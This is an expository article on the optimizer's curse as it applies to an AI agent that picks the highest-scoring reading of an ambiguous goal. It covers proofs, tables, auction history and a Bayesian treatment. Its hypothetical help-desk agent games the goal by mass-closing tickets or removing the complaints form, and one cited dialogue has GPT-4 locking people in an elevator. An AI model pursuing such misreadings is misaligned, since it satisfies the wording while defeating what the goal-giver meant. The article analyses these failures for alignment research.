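# The optimizer's curse when an agent chooses among many readings of its goal

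## What it means to choose among readings of a goal

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. The person who supplies the goal usually states it in a few words, which can mean several things. Each possible interpretation of those words is a *reading* of the goal. An agent with several readings might work out how much it could achieve under each and adopt the one under which it could achieve the most.

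An objection to this procedure comes from statistics. When someone picks the option with the highest of many uncertain estimates, that option tends to be worth less than its estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If something similar holds for readings, the reading with the highest score is more likely to be a *misreading* (any reading other than the one the goal-giver meant) than its plausibility alone suggests. But readings are not obviously estimates of anything, so we need exact definitions to check the argument.

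### From a sentence to a utility function

Suppose a manager tells the agent that runs a company's help desk, "get the number of open complaints down by Friday". To compare *plans*, the courses of action open to it, the agent needs something more definite than this sentence. The standard tool is a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every possible outcome, with higher scores for better outcomes. If a plan could have several outcomes, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the simplest model of choice as arg max, an operation that takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score.

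Many working systems have simpler goals. *Fully Autonomous AI* points out that in much of computer science, a goal is a state of the world that either comes about or does not, such as having enough paper clips rather than as many as possible. Such a goal still fits the scheme. Its utility function is 1 when the state holds and 0 otherwise, so a plan's score is the probability that it brings the state about.

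In this invented but ordinary example, the manager's sentence specifies a quantity and a deadline but not what counts as success. At least four utility functions fit it. R1 gives high scores to outcomes in which the customers' problems have gone away, which is what the manager meant. R2 counts only the tickets marked "closed" in the database. R3 gives higher scores when fewer new complaints arrive, and R4 when more complainants have had a reply.

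### Why one goal has several readings

A goal often has several readings because its wording is ambiguous. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares the written principles that developers give to AI models with statutes. In its example, "minimize harm", harm may mean only physical injury or may include emotional and reputational damage, and a model can switch unpredictably between the two. In one dialogue, GPT-4, an early model from OpenAI, controlled an elevator and had orders to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. Once the dialogue established that the city was in lockdown against a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. It later let them out on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good. The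 dialogue shows that the same text can support opposite actions, though one conversation with an old model can't show how often this happens.

Instructions can also be clear but incomplete. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) imagines a very capable system tasked with finding a process that rids a human body of cancerous cells without hurting the patient. That specification does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Likewise, the manager in the complaints case did not add "and do not simply close the tickets" because it seemed too obvious to mention.

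Tests of present-day agents, programs that act through software tools on a user's behalf, show the same thing in office work. *AM-Bench* (2026) advises users to state whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change, since these different results can look like one request. Agents in its tests seldom asked when the limits on a task were unclear. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent given the same underspecified instruction may follow different reasonable strategies on different runs, only some of which satisfy the evaluator. Clearer instructions made repeated runs more reliable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the agent should carry out and a near-copy in which it should refuse or ask. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. An ambiguous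 action is only one of eight reasons for holding back in that benchmark, so the figure doesn't measure how agents handle ambiguity alone.

A goal can have several readings even when nobody disputes its wording. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function $U$ is defined over the states of its model of the world, $O_0$. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, $O_1$, then $U$ assigns no numbers to the new model's states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. The paper proposes a map $\phi$ that translates each new state into an old one, or into a probability distribution over old ones. The agent can then score a new state by translating it and looking up the old score, which gives the new utility function $U \circ \phi$. A different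 $\phi$ may give a different utility function, and so a different reading of the goal.

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. Standing at the right end still seems the natural goal, but de Blanc allows that, at a stretch, the agent might aim for the fourth square from the left, where the goal lay in the old model. De Blanc's program searched for translations that let each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible. It found several local optima, translations that no small adjustment improves, and the best of ten runs put all the utility on the right end. The choice of reading depended only on the fit between the two models. Comparing how much the agent could achieve would not have helped, since the agent can walk to either square and get the full score under either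 reading.

In other cases the scores differ, and in a predictable direction. The article *ontology identification*, on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent learns that atoms have nuclei and that some carbon, called carbon-14, has two extra neutrons. Suppose a wide reading of the goal counts carbon-14 and a narrow one does not. For any plan, the wide reading counts at least as much diamond as the narrow one, so its best score is at least as high. An agent that adopts the highest-scoring reading will therefore never pick the narrower of two such readings, except in a tie, even if the goal-giver meant the narrower one.

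Some changes of model leave only one reasonable reading of a goal. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong contrasts a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, with extreme changes of ontology, where it is unclear what to do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in any other model that makes the same predictions. Roughly, the concept has to account for all the dependence between separate parts of a system, and it has to be possible to work it out from any one part. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because every chunk of the gas has the same temperature and, once that is known, the details of one chunk carry no information about the details of another. De Blanc's opening illustration was an agent that keeps a region at a set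 temperature and then switches its model from classical to quantum physics. By this standard, the agent's goal may be one of the easier ones to carry over, at least where the two theories predict the same observations.

### Plausibility, achievable value and true worth

The utility functions $U_1, \dots, U_n$ represent the readings. The *plausibility* $p_i$ is the probability, before anyone looks at the reading's score, that reading $i$ is the intended one. The plausibilities add up to 1. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses nearly the same setup, in which an agent holds a set of possible utility functions, each weighted by the probability that it is the "correct" one.

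Each reading has a plan that is best by its own lights, $\pi_i$. The score of that plan under that reading is the *achievable value*,

$$A_i = U_i(\pi_i) = \max_\pi U_i(\pi).$$

Let $c$ stand for the intended reading. The *true worth* of plan $\pi_i$ is its score under the intended reading,

$$T_i = U_c(\pi_i).$$

The agent can calculate every $A_i$, but it cannot calculate the $T_i$ because it does not know which reading is $c$. For the intended reading, the two quantities are equal, so $T_c = A_c$. No plan has a true worth above $A_c$, because $A_c$ is defined as the highest score any plan gets under $U_c$.

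In the complaints case, let 0 be what happens if the agent does nothing and 1 be complete success under the reading in question.

| Reading | Best plan | Plausibility $p_i$ | Achievable value $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (intended) | Solve the customers' problems | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| R2 | Mark tickets closed | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| R3 | Stop new complaints from arriving | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| R4 | Send every complainant a reply | 0.25 | 0.90 |

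The achievable values reflect how much the agent can do by Friday. Solving problems is slow, so it can get less than halfway. Closing every ticket takes one command. Taking down the complaints form stops nearly all new complaints, and an automatic message reaches most people who are waiting.

Since R1 is the intended reading, none of the four plans is truly worth more than 0.40. The 1.00 beside R2 overstates the true worth of closing the tickets by at least 0.60. The exact amount depends on how that plan scores under R1, and showing that requires a full table of plans against readings.

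### The rule and its two presuppositions

The rule under examination is "adopt the reading with the largest $A_i$". In symbols, the agent adopts

$$i^* = \arg\max_i A_i = \arg\max_i \max_\pi U_i(\pi).$$

Written the second way, the rule is a search over plans and readings at once. A planner could follow it without anybody having stated it, by trying out readings together with plans and returning the pair with the best score. The formula doesn't include the plausibilities, so once a reading is on the list, the rule treats it the same whether its plausibility is 0.01 or 0.90. In the complaints case, the rule picks R2.

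Both the rule and the charge against it assume that one of the readings is the intended one. That is open to doubt, since people often give instructions without having settled every case. Commenters on *implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argue over whether there is a true boundary between diamonds and everything else. Without one, there would seem to be no fact for the agent to get right. A more modest position in the same exchange is that the true function can leave some cases open, such as a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and reassembles. That position is enough here, because the definition of $T_i$ only needs $U_c$ to have a value for the handful of plans $\pi_i$. The manager can know that the instruction was not meant to get unsolved tickets closed without having a view on duplicates. Letting the plausibilities add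 up to 1 also assumes that the intended reading is on the list, an instance of what Demski and Garrabrant call realizability. The complaints case satisfies this assumption by construction, but a real agent's list may omit the intended reading.

Comparing $A_i$ with $A_j$ also assumes that all the scores share a scale, which utility functions do not come with. Multiplying all of a function's scores by ten does not change how it ranks plans. In an example from Armstrong, an agent thinks it equally likely that the right thing is to bake cakes and that the right thing is to cause deaths, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. Unless it asks for guidance first, it will cause the deaths, since half of three is more than half of one. Because the two readings are equally plausible, the agent follows the one on which it can score higher. But the sum treats one cake under the first reading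 as equal to one death under the second. If a cake counted for four instead of one, the agent would bake the cake.

Philosophers have met this difficulty in studying moral uncertainty, which is about how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an introductory post, distinguishes between having scores that show how many units better one outcome is than another and having units that can be compared with those of a rival theory. A theory can have the first without the second. Some philosophers conclude that weighing rival theories against each other is hopeless. Christian Tarsney replies that precise comparisons are often possible among theories that share enough principles. The four readings of the manager's sentence look like a favourable case, because they concern the same customers, the same tickets and the same week. Even so, setting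 complete success at 1 under each reading is a decision, and the outcome depends on it. If full success under R1 were worth more than two and a half times full success under R2, R1 would have the largest achievable value and the rule would choose correctly.

On the scale in the table it chooses R2, and R2 has a plausibility of 0.15. So before any argument about selection, the adopted reading already has an 85 percent chance of being a misreading. The charge against the rule has to be stronger than that. It is that the high score is itself evidence against the reading that has it:

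$$P(i^* = c \mid A_1, \dots, A_n) < p_{i^*}.$$

An agent that knew the plausibilities and then learned that R2 had the highest score, 1.00, should therefore put the chance that the manager meant R2 below 0.15.

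## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The claim that a high score counts against a reading comes from a result about estimates, which is easiest to see when the goal is known. Suppose the help-desk agent knows that the manager wants the customers' problems solved, and it has a rough forecast of how much each of four approaches would achieve by Friday. If it picks the approach with the highest forecast, it will usually achieve less than it forecast, even if its forecasts are right on average.

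### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The idea entered the literature in 1971, when Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield published a paper on auctions of drilling rights. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which the company had won everything it bid on, which strained its budget for a couple of years.

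Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, sets out the three engineers' argument. Several companies bid for the same tract of land, which is worth the same to all of them. Each company's experts estimate that worth. Their estimates are right on average but vary widely, because nobody can measure the oil before drilling. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is likely to be a company whose experts guessed too high. It then either pays more than the tract is worth or earns less than it expected. Economists call both outcomes the winner's curse. *On Competitive Bidding* later put the argument into a formal model and found that it holds much more generally than the engineers had claimed.

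Bids in those years varied enough for this to matter. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler grants that such figures do not prove that anyone bid irrationally. Later studies of leases in the Gulf of Mexico reached different conclusions about whether the winners lost money. Walter Mead and two colleagues found that 1,223 leases lost an average of about $192,000 each. Kenneth Hendricks and two colleagues, who used a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, found that the firms would have made a profit. But they also calculated the factor by which each of 18 frequent bidders should have multiplied all its bids. The median factor was 0.68, and 12 of the 18 firms should have bid less than they did.

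Experiments give cleaner evidence, because the experimenter knows the true value. Thaler describes one in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions among business students for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, which was too low, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the winners still overpaid by about $2 on average.

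The same thing happens without an auction. Keith Brown pointed out in 1974 that a firm that picks a few investment projects from many will tend to earn less from them than it projected, even if its projections for all the projects are unbiased overall. J. Richard Harrison and James March (1984) studied what they called postdecision surprise, the difference between what a decision-maker expected and what she got. According to Thaler, they showed that results will systematically fall short of expectations when there are many alternatives or great uncertainty. Thaler gives the example of a university department that is hiring. The more candidates it interviews, the better the person it hires, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

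*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its current name. It considers one decision-maker who estimates the values of many options, whereas in an auction many bidders estimate the value of one thing. The mathematics is nearly the same, and such an auction corresponds to a choice among options whose true values are all equal.

### Why the expected disappointment cannot be negative

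Let there be $n$ options with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$. The true value of an option is what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. It is a fixed number, though nobody knows it. The decision-maker has only the estimates $V_1, \dots, V_n$, which contain random errors. The estimates are unbiased, which means that each is right on average:

$$E[V_i] = \mu_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

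Let $s$ be the selected option, the one with the largest estimate, and let $b$ be the option with the largest true value. The disappointment is $V_s - \mu_s$. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a three-step proof.

1. No option is truly worth more than $b$, so $\mu_b \ge \mu_s$. Subtracting the larger number leaves less, which gives $V_s - \mu_s \ge V_s - \mu_b$.
2. No option has a higher estimate than $s$, so $V_s \ge V_b$. This gives $V_s - \mu_b \ge V_b - \mu_b$.
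3. Together, these show that the disappointment is always at least $V_b - \mu_b$, the error in the estimate of the truly best option. That error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased. Therefore

$$E[V_s - \mu_s] \ge E[V_b - \mu_b] = 0.$$

Each option's estimate is unbiased, but $E[V_s - \mu_s]$ need not be zero, because which option is $s$ depends on the errors. An option is more likely to be selected when its error is positive. The third step can use unbiasedness for the best option $b$ because $b$ is the same option whatever the errors are.

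The proof does not require the errors to be normal, independent or equal in size. It concerns the average over many possible sets of errors, so an individual choice need not disappoint. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) proves a more general version and shows that the average disappointment is strictly above zero whenever there is a chance of selecting the wrong option.

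The same steps also separate two things that the word "disappointment" can hide:

$$E[V_s - \mu_s] = E[V_s - \mu_b] + E[\mu_b - \mu_s].$$

The last term is the average value lost by not choosing the best option. The term before it is the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the value of the best option, and steps 2 and 3 show that its average can't be negative. So the expected disappointment is at least as large as the expected loss from choosing wrongly, and it can be much larger.

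The bias also arises when the number of options is unlimited, as when a decision-maker chooses how to divide money among forty assets. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, study problems in which a decision-maker looks for the decision with the lowest average cost in a sample of data. The sample cost of the chosen decision is, on average, lower than its true expected cost. They derive this from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of a minimum is no higher than the minimum of the averages. They also connect it with overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data better than new data.

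### How large the disappointment is

The size depends on the errors, so a definite figure needs further assumptions. The simplest case has equal true values and independent normal errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. If all the true values are zero, the disappointment is just the largest of $n$ random errors. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one error is at most $v$. The largest error is at most $v$ only if all of them are, which has probability $F(v)^n$. Differentiating gives its density, $n F(v)^{n-1} f(v)$, where $f$ is the density of a single error. The expected disappointment is therefore

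$$\int v \, n F(v)^{n-1} f(v) \, dv.$$

Selection multiplies the probability density of an error $v$ by $nF(v)^{n-1}$. With three options, this factor is 0.75 for an error at the median and close to 3 for one near the top of the distribution, so very large positive errors are almost three times as common among winning estimates as among estimates in general.

| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
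|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose that each of the agent's four ways of solving the customers' problems would achieve 0.40 on the scale from 0 to 1, and that its forecasts vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest forecast will average about 0.50, so the agent will tell the manager to expect about 0.50 and deliver 0.40. With a hundred ways, the highest forecast would average 0.65 and the result would still be 0.40.

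The disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 10 to 100 adds less than going from 1 to 10. But the disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the forecast errors, so doubling that standard deviation doubles the disappointment. Beyond the first few options, better forecasts reduce it much more than a shorter list does.

The disappointment does not average out over many separate choices. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a decision tree in which a person first learns which of several situations she is in and then takes the better-looking of two options. If she values the tree by averaging the winning estimates, she will overvalue it, because each of those estimates is too high on average. Suppose the help desk sorts its complaints into ten types and the agent picks between two equally good methods for each, with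 independent errors. Together, the ten winning forecasts will overshoot by $5.6\sigma$ on average, with a standard deviation of only about $2.6\sigma$, so the agent will almost certainly fall short of its total forecast.

Options in real decisions usually differ in value, which makes the disappointment smaller. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values $-\Delta$, $0$ and $+\Delta$, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. An error in the simulation made the disappointments reported in the original paper too small. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct values.

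| Gap $\Delta$ between options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper listed a disappointment of 0.22 for a gap of 1.0, less than half the correct figure, and many copies of the old table still circulate. The effect has the same direction in both versions. When the best option is far enough ahead, errors seldom change which option has the highest estimate, so that estimate is usually an unbiased estimate of the best option. But the gap has to be large compared with the noise. Even when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is almost two-thirds of what it is when they are equal.

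### Errors that the options share

So far the errors have been independent, but in practice estimates for different options often depend on the same uncertain number. Smith and Winkler describe several plans for developing an oil field that all use one estimate of how much oil is there. The agent's four forecasts might all depend on one guess about how many complaints come from a single billing fault.

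In the simplest illustration, two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The decision-maker chooses the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and therefore that the chosen estimate is too high. On average, the chosen estimate exceeds the true value by half the fixed amount. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. If they always err in opposite directions, one is always too high, and the decision-maker always chooses it.

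Write each estimate as $V_i = \mu_i + C + e_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the option's true value, $C$ is an error common to all the options and $e_i$ is an error specific to option $i$. Adding the same $C$ to every estimate doesn't change which is largest, so choosing the highest estimate favours high values of $e_i$ but not of $C$. If the true values are equal and the errors are normal, with correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the figures in the table of sizes are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves them. This doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. A bad guess about the billing fault can still put all four far off, but it makes them too high as often as too low.

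This assumes that $C$ averages zero. If forecasters are generally too optimistic, it does not, and their optimism adds to the effect of selection. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example in which every estimate is too high by half a standard deviation. With one option, all of the disappointment comes from this bias. With ten options, the total disappointment is 2.04 standard deviations, of which selection accounts for 1.54, or about 75 percent.

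Large transport projects often cost more than planned, and researchers have usually blamed optimism or promoters who deliberately understate the costs. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also tried to measure how much of the overrun comes from systematic bias and how much from selection, using data on 5,610 transport infrastructure decisions between 2000 and 2014, each with 1 to 33 alternatives. Costs ran over by $2.77 billion in total, and they attributed only about 24 percent of this to systematic bias. By their definition, selection accounts for the rest. The split depends on their statistical model, since nobody can observe what the rejected alternatives would have cost. If the split is roughly right, training forecasters to be less optimistic would leave most of the overrun in place.

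### When the highest estimate is the wrong choice

Choosing the highest estimate may still be the right decision. The post on decision trees makes this point, explaining that the "curse" is that a naive estimate of the outcome is too optimistic, not that the optimizer decides badly. If the agent expects to solve half of the problems and solves two-fifths, but no other option would have solved more, then it chose correctly even though its prediction was too high. An agent that only ranked its options, without putting numbers on them, could make the same choices and would have no estimate for the outcome to fall short of.

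The reply is correct in one important case, when the errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation and the agent has the same expectations about every option before seeing the estimates. A higher estimate is then always better evidence of a higher true value. The agent should expect the winning option to be worth less than its estimate, but it should expect the other options to be worth even less, so the option with the highest estimate is still the best pick.

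In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, the disappointment can fall while the average loss from choosing wrongly rises. When all three options are equal, the disappointment is at its largest, 0.85, but the decision-maker can't lose anything by choosing wrongly because there is no wrong choice. When the gap between options is 1.0, the disappointment is only 0.54, but she misses the best option 27 percent of the time and loses at least 1.0 each time, for an average loss of at least 0.27. She still does much better by following the estimates than by choosing at random, which would find the best option only a third of the time.

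The reply fails when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose the agent could also hand the complaints to an outside firm, which is certain to achieve 0.45. The agent's own four methods are each worth only 0.40, but there is a 77 percent chance that at least one of their forecasts will come out above 0.45, and then the agent will turn down the better option. This happens because errors can raise the forecasts for the four methods but not the estimate for the firm.

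An example from the literature on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, makes the contrast more extreme. An agent has ten possible actions and an unbiased estimate of the value of each. Five actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate among the good actions will usually be around 12. Each bad action has about a 37 percent chance of an estimate above 12, so the chance that none of the five has one is about $0.63^5$, or 10 percent.

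The agent picks a bad action about 90 percent of the time. The action it picks is worth about −17 on average, although the agent's estimate of it averages close to 100. Choosing at random would do better, with an average of −5, and taking any of the five actions that the agent can estimate well would do better still.

In that example the noisy actions are also the bad ones, but they don't have to be, as a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* showed with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is marked with an estimate of its contents and a measure of how noisy that estimate is. The first is marked 50, with no noise. The other nine have errors equal to the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and their estimates range from 36 to 60. The box marked 60 looks best, but the largest of nine such errors is typically about 12, so one would expect a highest mark of roughly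 60 even if each of the nine boxes held slightly fewer than 50 coins. Each of them actually held 45.

Another commenter on the same post observed that correcting the estimates will usually leave the choice unchanged. That is right as long as the options are about equally hard to estimate. When they are not, the decision-maker needs to know how noisy each estimate is and what values were likely beforehand. Smith and Winkler's remedy of combining each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing requires both.

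## When the top-scoring reading is probably a misreading

In the cases so far, the agent knew what the manager wanted and was unsure only how well each approach would work. An agent that chooses among readings can also choose one that nobody meant, even if it correctly calculates what a plan would achieve under that reading. Research on the optimizer's curse deals with options rather than readings, so an argument about readings has to start from the definitions of achievable value and true worth.

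A misreading that outscores the intended reading always scores higher than its plan is truly worth. But a high score makes a reading less likely to be the intended one only under some conditions.

### Two ways for a score to be too high

An agent rarely knows the achievable value $A_i$ exactly. It has an estimate, $\hat{A}_i$. If it adopts reading $i$ and carries out the best plan, its disappointment is the estimate minus the plan's true worth $T_i$, which splits into two gaps:

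$$\hat{A}_i - T_i = (\hat{A}_i - A_i) + (A_i - T_i).$$

The term $\hat{A}_i - A_i$ is the estimation gap, and $A_i - T_i$ is the interpretation gap. Under R4, the manager wants every complainant to get a reply. Suppose the agent estimates that an automatic message will achieve 0.97, but it can achieve at most 0.90 because some addresses are out of date. The estimation gap is 0.07. The interpretation gap is the difference between 0.90 and the message's value to a manager who wanted the problems solved.

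The estimation gap behaves like the errors in the help desk's forecasts, though it can also be negative when the agent stops searching before it finds the best plan. More computation and data bring the gap closer to zero, for example when the agent checks the addresses, simulates the plan or looks at more plans.

None of this changes the interpretation gap. An agent with unlimited computing power would know that $A_4$ is exactly 0.90 but still not know $T_4$, because $T_4$ depends on what the manager meant. Better calculation can even lead the agent to adopt a worse reading. Suppose it first assumes that it must close tickets one at a time and will get through 30 percent of them by Friday. R2, the reading that counts closed tickets, then has the lowest estimate of the four. When the agent finds the command that closes every ticket at once, its estimate for R2 becomes more accurate and rises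 from last place to first, so the rule now picks R2.

Since computation can remove the estimation gap, the rest of the argument sets it to zero and assumes that the agent knows every $A_i$.

### Why a misreading that wins must disappoint

Suppose the rule picks a misreading $i$. Its achievable value is then at least as high as that of the intended reading, so $A_i \ge A_c$. Since no plan is truly worth more than $A_c$,

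$$T_i \le A_c \le A_i.$$

The disappointment $A_i - T_i$ is therefore at least $A_i - A_c$, the margin by which the misreading won. In the complaints case, this minimum is 0.60 for R2, 0.55 for R3 and 0.50 for R4.

The inequality for readings holds every time and requires no probabilities, whereas the proof for options assumed unbiased estimates and reached a conclusion only about averages. Unbiasedness can't be assumed for readings, because nothing makes the interpretation gaps of misreadings average zero. The inequality still assumes, as the rule does, that there is an intended reading and that all scores share a scale.

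An agent that follows the rule will therefore never choose a plan that is worth more than its score. If it adopts the intended reading, the plan is worth exactly its score. If it adopts a misreading, the plan is worth less, unless the two readings tie and the plan is also a best plan under the intended reading.

How much this matters to the manager is a separate question. As with options, the disappointment splits into an error in the forecast and a loss from choosing wrongly:

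$$A_i - T_i = (A_i - A_c) + (A_c - T_i).$$

Only the loss, $A_c - T_i$, harms the manager. Suppose the best way to stop new complaints had been to repair a billing fault that had caused most of the old ones. The agent would have adopted R3, a misreading, and its forecast would have been too high, but the customers' problems would mostly have gone away.

The inequality also doesn't show how often the rule picks a misreading. If the rule did so for one instruction in a hundred, it would overstate the value of its plan for that one and be right for the other ninety-nine. The objection to the rule is about how often it picks a misreading, so it needs a probability argument.

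### When a high score counts against a reading

Consider many instructions like the manager's. Let $f_c$ be the probability density of the scores of intended readings across these instructions, and let $f_m$ be the density for misreadings. Assume that, whichever reading is the intended one, the scores are independent of each other. If reading $i$ is the intended one, the density of the whole set of scores is $f_c(A_i)$ multiplied by $f_m(A_j)$ for every other reading $j$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies this by the plausibility $p_i$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After cancelling the common factors,

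$$P(i = c \mid A_1, \dots, A_n) = \frac{p_i \, L(A_i)}{\sum_k p_k \, L(A_k)}, \qquad L(a) = \frac{f_c(a)}{f_m(a)}.$$

The ratio $L(a)$ is how often intended readings score around $a$ divided by how often misreadings do. When all the readings are equally plausible, each reading's chance of being the intended one is proportional to $L$ at its score.

The formula gives an exact test of the charge. Learning the scores lowers the top reading's probability when its ratio is below the average ratio on the list, weighted by plausibility:

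$$L(A_{i^*}) < \sum_k p_k \, L(A_k).$$

If the ratio is above that average, the high score is evidence in the reading's favour.

Suppose intended readings and misreadings have the same distribution of scores. Then $L$ is 1 everywhere, and the scores don't change how plausible any reading is. Among ten equally plausible readings, the top-scoring one is the intended one 10 percent of the time, the same as a reading drawn at random. An agent that picks the top-scoring reading will still nearly always be disappointed. With normally distributed scores, the top score exceeds the intended reading's score by 1.54 standard deviations on average, the same figure as for ten equally good options. So the optimizer's curse can appear at full strength even when the scores give no information about which reading the goal-giver meant, and the curse alone doesn't show that a high score makes a reading more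 likely to be a misreading.

The missing step is a difference between the two distributions. Let both be normal with mean 0, and let the scores of intended readings have a standard deviation of 1 and those of misreadings a standard deviation of 2. The ratio is then

$$L(a) = 2e^{-3a^2/8}.$$

It is 2 for a score of 0, about 0.45 for a score of 2 and about 0.07 for a score of 3. The intended reading comes top of ten only if its score $x$ is above all nine misreadings, so the chance of this is

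$$\int \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x/2)^9 \, dx \approx 0.023,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of a standard normal variable and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that it falls below $z$. The rule is right about 2.3 percent of the time, less than a quarter as often as a random draw.

In this example, a very low score counts against a reading as much as a very high one, because misreadings are more common at both extremes. An agent that knew the two distributions would choose the reading whose score was closest to 0, and it would be right about 19 percent of the time. The scores are informative, but picking the highest one favors misreadings.

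### How a missing requirement raises a score

Whether the charge holds for real instructions depends on where misreadings tend to score, and there is a structural reason to expect many of them at the top. Suppose the manager wants an outcome that meets several requirements, and a misreading leaves one out. Every outcome that succeeds under the intended reading also succeeds under the misreading, so no plan scores lower under the misreading, and a plan that ignores the missing requirement may score higher. Therefore $A_i \ge A_c$. The diamond-making agent's wide and narrow readings were related in this way.

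Suppose the intended reading has five requirements, the agent must meet all of them to succeed, and it meets each with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others.

| Reading | Requirements | Achievable value |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one requirement | 6 | 0.26 |
| Intended | 5 | 0.33 |
| Drops one | 4 | 0.41 |
| Drops two | 3 | 0.51 |
| Drops all five | 0 | 1.00 |

If a list contains as many readings that add a requirement as readings that drop one, the intended reading scores near the middle, with misreadings above and below it. This resembles the example in which misreadings had the same mean and a larger spread. The top-scoring reading in such a list always drops a requirement. If the list contains a reading for every subset of the five requirements, there are 32 candidates and the intended reading scores lowest. The reading that requires nothing scores highest, because any plan succeeds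 under it.

These figures probably understate the effect, because they keep the chance of meeting each remaining requirement at 0.8. An agent that no longer has to meet one requirement can choose a different plan and do better on the others, and it gains more if the dropped requirement was more constraining. R2 drops the requirement that someone solve the customer's problem, and its achievable value is 1.00, compared with 0.40 for R1.

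An agent also seems more likely to omit requirements from its readings than to invent them. People leave out what seems too obvious to say, as the manager did, and an agent that builds its readings from the words of the instruction has to supply those unstated requirements itself. This explanation is plausible but not based on measurement, and the opposite error is possible. If the manager only wanted the database tidied before an audit, R2 would be the intended reading and R1 would add a requirement. An agent that habitually reads too much into instructions would often give the intended reading the top score.

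The pattern also does not hold for every goal. It holds when leaving out a requirement never lowers the score of any outcome, as with goals that count as achieved only if every requirement is met. It can fail when the score is an average across the parts of a task. If one part is 90 percent achievable and another 30 percent, the correct reading scores 60 percent, and a reading that leaves out the easy part scores 30 percent.

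A more capable agent does not necessarily face a larger gap either. In the five-requirement example, dropping one requirement adds 0.08 when the agent meets each with probability 0.8, the largest gain at any probability. At 0.99 it adds less than 0.01. An agent that can fully satisfy every reading will score them all close to 1, so the scores will no longer help it distinguish between them.

A more basic limit is that a high score is new evidence only if it gives the agent information it did not use in setting the plausibilities. R2 scores high because it leaves out whether anyone solves the customers' problems. If the agent set R2's plausibility at 0.15 because it had noticed this omission, lowering the figure again because of the high score would count the same fact twice. The score is most likely to add new evidence when the agent judged plausibility by how well each reading fits the wording,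 and discovered only while planning how much one of them permits.

### Evidence from people and firms

Management researchers have studied a similar problem, how to judge ability from success. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) argue that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability, and that this depends on whether skill alone could produce an extreme performance or luck is also needed.

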